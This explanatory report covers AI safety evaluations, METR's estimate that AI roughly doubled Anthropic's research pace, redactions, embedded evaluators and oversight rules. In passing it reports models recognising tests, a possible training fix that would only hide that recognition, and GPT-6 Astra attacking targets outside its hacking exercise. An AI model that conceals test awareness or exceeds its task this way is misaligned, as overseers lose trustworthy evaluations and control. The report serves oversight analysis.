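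Anthropic warns in its post that existing evaluations can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. Small choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and what order the answers appear in, can change a result. Anthropic also thinks refusal rates can mislead. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test but would fail a person in crisis who needed support. The company argues that testers should use longer conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually.

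Ryan reports that Anthropic asks developers to give priority to three steps:

- Define what they want to measure before they test it.
- Check AI graders against human judgement.
- Report the uncertainty in their results.

Such a general admission does Anthropic little harm, but the post is useful because it sets a standard that one of the main developers has publicly accepted. Readers can apply it to Anthropic's own 43% by asking whether people checked the judge's scores and how much the figure would change if the company repeated the audit. They can ask OpenAI the same questions about the monitor that counted 34 flags for Astra.

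One of Anthropic's precautions may increase evaluation awareness. After its own incidents, the company temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, and tightened the environments for others. This was sensible, because a model under test can do real damage. But an environment without a working internet connection looks less like ordinary work, so a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. A developer that restricts internet access in this way should report how often its models recognised tests before and after the change.

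### Does criticism punish candour?

Nearly every objection to OpenAI's simulation uses a number that OpenAI chose to publish. If it had left out the awareness rates and Apollo's caveat, critics would have had much less evidence. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further and raises the possibility that some of Astra's "better aligned" behaviour is a warning sign. A company lawyer who reads enough of this criticism might reasonably advise the company to publish less next time.

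The worry is real, but critics can question a conclusion and still credit the disclosure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* calls that card particularly thorough and honest about its limits, and says the paper's own objections don't show that the model is unsafe. cheema likewise acknowledges Anthropic's effort to measure evaluation awareness before asking for what is missing. Criticism like this helps a company that wants readers to believe it, because it identifies what the company should add.

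If customers and journalists punish a developer because its model often mentions tests, the developer's easiest response is to train the model to stop mentioning them. The reported rate would fall, but the model would recognise as many tests as before, and nobody outside the company could tell. It is better to criticise a developer for leaving out the number of transcripts, the method or the effect on behaviour, because it can fix those omissions only by disclosing more.

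Critics also need to spend some time on companies that publish little. An outside reader can write ten pages about a detailed system card and hardly a paragraph about a thin one, so the more open company gets more criticism even if its model is safer. Regulators could reduce this imbalance by requiring every large developer to report the same few measures. At least one of those measures would have to be independent of the model's written reasoning. Otherwise, every developer would have a reason to make its models reveal less in that reasoning.

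## What do outside evaluators add to AI developers' own safety reports?

With enough access, an outside evaluator can compare a developer's public statements with its internal data. The non-profit METR did this at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much Anthropic's AI models were speeding up the company's research. When models help build their successors, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. It matters for safety because each successor arrives sooner, which leaves less time to check each model before it starts work on the next.

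Anthropic has set a threshold for this risk, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. If the company says its research hasn't yet doubled in speed, it is also saying that these precautions are not yet due.

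### Four statements about the pace of research

In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). On September 22, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. METR published a short summary of its own tests of Opus 5.5 the same day. Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

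| Date in 2026 | Document | Basis | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Internal data, models as of July 15 | Research significantly faster because of AI, but not twice as fast |
| September 22 | Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | Internal data | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| September 22 | METR's summary for Opus 5.5 | Ten business days of access, with Anthropic able to edit the text | Agreed with Anthropic, according to the system card |
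| November 5 | METR's assessment | Eleven weeks inside the company | Capabilities improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |

The four documents cover different dates and models, and they don't all measure the same thing. This may be why the last row seems to contradict the others and METR seems to contradict itself.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

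For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because the result also depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of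 1.3 or 3.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster than it was. METR's finding therefore applies to well-specified tasks and doesn't show that Claude became twice as good at everything.

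The estimate relies on data that outsiders don't normally see. METR had scores for three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. In the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7. Adding the newer models raised the figure to 1.9.

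The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models also rule out a more comforting explanation, that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The released models alone leave that explanation open, so a researcher with an ordinary Claude account could not have ruled it out, however carefully they tested those models.

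### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this number very uncertain. The argument relies partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the extra speed. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it lasted.

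Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

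In a made-up example, a project's time is split evenly between writing code and running experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times faster but doesn't speed up the experiments, the project takes 56% as long as before, which makes it only 1.8 times as fast. A better coding model won't help much after that, because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments.

The eightfold figure resembles Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to this increase and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Even if he is right, his figure is for each researcher's output rather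 than the company's rate of progress, so it doesn't conflict with METR's later estimate.

### Do Anthropic and METR contradict each other?

The two organisations made different comparisons. Anthropic asked how much faster its research was than it would have been without AI. METR asked how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and then estimated how much of the difference was due to AI.

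METR's figures can be converted into an answer to Anthropic's question. Call the old pace 1 and the new pace 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without it would have been 1.2. The effect of AI is then:

2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67

METR's central figures imply that AI made research about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. The same calculation gives 2.1 if the true acceleration was 3, and 1.2 if it was 1.3. These estimates are all slightly too low if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025. For example, if it was making research 10% faster then, the central estimate rises from 1.67 to 1.83.

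According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card put the speedup at 1.5 or more. That range includes 1.67, so the two organisations may have disagreed very little about how much AI was contributing in the autumn.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference. Anthropic published the card before METR had finished collecting data, and one of the three unreleased models finished training around then or later. Anthropic also said it had seen no *sustained* doubling, which is a harder standard to meet than a high figure in the latest month.

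METR's two documents are compatible as well. METR published the September summary only about six weeks into the longer assessment. A reader who saw METR's name beside the system card might have assumed that METR had already checked the company's claims about its research pace in depth, but that work was still going on.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

In its other report of November 5, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the August risk report with a private version that Anthropic had shared. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

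In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speedup did exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

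Anthropic's public sentence accurately stated its best estimate but left out the most important fact, that the company thought it might already be over its own threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared journal articles on antidepressants with the FDA's files. Most individual statements were defensible, but the overall impression was too favourable.

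An early warning threshold is meant to be reached before models become dangerous, so that a company has time to prepare. The disagreement about the threshold therefore does not mean that METR thought the models were dangerous. If Anthropic judges that it is just under the threshold when it may be over, the likely result is a delay in its security and monitoring work.

METR's November estimate of 1.9 nearly meets the threshold if two years of progress in one year is enough, whatever the cause. If AI must account for the whole doubling, Anthropic was probably still below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed it.

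In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed the same section of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and because people are bad at estimating such things. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR found something close to this six months later, which supports the May review.

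### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the threshold.

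Anthropic's public warnings soon became much stronger than "not yet by a factor of 2". On November 24, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) pointed its audience to a TechCrunch story whose headline said that Anthropic had warned it was very close to AI that can build itself. A warning about what is coming doesn't settle whether the company has crossed its current threshold. To answer METR properly, Anthropic would need to give its own estimate, say whether it compares the present with the past or with a world without AI, and explain how it treats an estimate that is almost exactly at the threshold.

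### What the redactions cost the reader

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

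METR reported that it had seen no significant limit on computing power, data or new methods that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic's redactions included the reasons. METR also said that its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in it. Without the reasons, an outside expert who thought METR had missed a bottleneck would have little of its analysis to dispute.

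McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that describing what is driving the speedup would give competitors "a roadmap", which would make the risks that worry METR worse. The argument is reasonable, since a less careful developer would want a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research. But a company with no interest in safety would make the same argument to protect its trade secrets. McCandlish's other reason for the redactions was commercial sensitivity, and readers cannot tell which ones were made for which reason.

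METR's conclusions are still quite valuable even though other experts can't see the evidence behind them. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. But hiding the evidence is a weakness, because other experts are most useful when evidence is ambiguous. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

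The list of what is missing helps readers. In Dye's theory of disclosure, a company gains from silence because outsiders don't know whether it has anything to hide. METR's readers, by contrast, know that the hidden evidence exists and which conclusions depend on it, and they have the word of someone who has read it.

Anthropic's consent to the report is only limited evidence of candour. A finding that research has doubled in speed is worrying for safety, but it may have appealed to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The review of the August report is better evidence, because Anthropic gained nothing obvious from letting METR say that the company had understated the acceleration.

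### Employee-like access for METR

On October 15, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic announced a separate and more permanent arrangement. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

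An embedded evaluator is an assessor who works inside the company in this way. The idea came from a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI has promised to do something similar.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
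|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None named in October |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. It is in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

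A first-tier evaluator may find something important and be unable to tell anyone outside Anthropic. Its work is still useful because Anthropic can fix the problem, but a favourable review from the first tier should count for less with the public than the same review from the third. If Anthropic can block publication, readers can't know how many unfavourable reviews they never saw.

### The dispute over who controls publication

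Evaluators had to negotiate for the right to publish. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed terms under which developers would allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

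The conflict is hard to avoid because the same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, an evaluator may need to know how a company trains a model to judge whether the model could have learned to hide its intentions, but that information is also valuable to the company's rivals.

The terms of METR's work with AI developers varied widely over five months. In June, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the November assessment, Anthropic could not change METR's main conclusions but could redact anything non-public. Under the embedded arrangement, METR can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

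On paper, the newest terms are by far the best. Data on how much AI speeds up research doesn't obviously fall into any of the protected categories, so an embedded version of the November assessment might have kept more of its evidence. But a company could interpret "model architecture" very broadly. METR's first embedded reports will show how Anthropic interprets the phrase, especially if METR uses its right to complain.

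### Objections to embedded evaluators

Critics point out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, much as factories in Gujarat chose the auditors who gave them falsely clean reports. Anthropic's defenders can reply that random assignment would help little with so few qualified evaluators, and that METR is well known enough that dropping it after a critical report would be embarrassing, though small, little-known evaluators lack that protection.

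Money is less of a problem for METR than for others. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for assessing risk, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the credits that pay for the use of a model. KSL reports that donations fund its work. The free tokens are worth something, and METR used Anthropic's mostly to analyse data for the assessment. An evaluator that analyses a company's data with the company's own model trusts that product to some extent. Kwa disclosed that Claude, but no second human, had checked the mathematics in his July estimate. But METR probably depends more on access, since its influence comes largely from seeing what nobody else outside the company can see.

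Faculty is less independent. It is paid for this work, and its parent company, Accenture, has a stake in Claude's success. Accenture and Anthropic agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that designs new products based on Claude. Faculty's engineers may be excellent at finding faults, and Anthropic has good reason to want their help before release. But for readers outside the company, a clean report from Faculty is not much more independent than one from Anthropic.

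A different worry is that people who share an office with Anthropic's staff will come to think like them. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for the government, so a bank can't refuse them, and they can call on the regulator's powers if the bank ignores them. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and has no such powers. It can publish, though, whereas bank inspectors' reports are normally confidential.

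Evaluators who work at a distance from a company can miss important changes. The FAA failed to examine the later version of MCAS because its certification engineers did not know that Boeing had changed it. An evaluator who hears a developer's staff talk about their work every day is less likely to miss such a change. METR could limit the loss of independence by moving its staff out of Anthropic after a year or so and having someone who never worked there review their conclusions.

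Embedded evaluators also can't stop a company from releasing a model. If METR reports that a model is dangerous, Anthropic can publish the report and release the model anyway. According to Reuters, AI companies promote outside evaluation as a way to advance safely without slowing down, which suits their interests. Supporters of the scheme would answer that publicity can lead people with power to act. thezvi, who praised Anthropic for allowing the November assessment and wanted fewer redactions, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full version.

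Testers can sometimes find something useful without working inside the company. In the UK AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked targets outside its hacking exercise in 12% of runs, but in only 0.4% when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

### Four levels of assurance

Outside assessments range from a few days of testing to months inside a company, and "independently assessed" could describe any of them. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels in January 2026 to make the difference clear. At higher levels, an auditor has to rely less on what the company says.

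At the first level, auditors spend a limited time examining one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second and third, they get deeper access, look at how the whole company is run as well as its systems, and take progressively less on trust. At the fourth, they check the company continuously, using methods that would work even if it was trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

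METR's ten-day review of Opus 5.5 seems to reach the first level at best, because METR examined one question and Anthropic could edit the result. The November assessment went further, because METR saw internal data over 11 weeks and could compare a private report with the public one. But it was still far below the fourth level. The interviews excluded some sensitive topics, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases, and METR worked mostly with figures that Anthropic's staff had collected. Anthropic probably could have hidden an unreleased model from METR if it had wanted to.

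Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. The levels are useful because they distinguish a company's apparent honesty from the honesty an assessment can prove. They would also make companies easier to compare. At present, one developer can invite METR in for three months and another can hire a consultant for a week, and both can truthfully say that outsiders tested their models.

An audit's level describes how thorough the assessment was, not how safe the company is. A developer could pass a first-level audit and fail a third-level one without changing anything. A customer therefore needs to know both the level and the result, and a company that advertises only the level is presenting a thorough audit as if it were a favorable one.

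### What governments require

The table compares the main rules and agreements on outside assessment.

| Rule | What it requires of outside assessment | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | No outside assessment, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk | Since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that sign the code must use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
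| White House accord | An external auditor, as a voluntary commitment | Signed on September 29, 2026 |
| Illinois's AI safety law | A yearly audit by an outside auditor without financial conflicts | From 2028 |

California's rule is easy to follow, because a developer that used no outside evaluators can simply say so. Readers still learn from that disclosure that the developer had no outside assessment.

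The EU's code goes further, but it has two large exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable in a field with so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help new ones start. The EU's AI Office has a stronger power to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the developer's information is not enough. No company has offered to let a regulator choose the tester.

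The six companies that signed the White House accord, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also agreed to internal controls and a board committee. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has since called for legislation and set out five elements he regards as the minimum.

Illinois has the strictest American rules on independence. An arrangement like METR's would probably satisfy its ban on financial conflicts, but Faculty's might not, given Accenture's joint investment with Anthropic. Even with an honest auditor, a developer could redact most of the evidence from the published report, as Anthropic did in November, and might still comply, depending on how strictly Illinois limits redactions. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a developer could stop inviting outside evaluators without breaking either state law in the table, as long as it disclosed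 this. If it had signed the White House accord, it would be breaking its commitment to use an external auditor, but nobody could take it to court for that.
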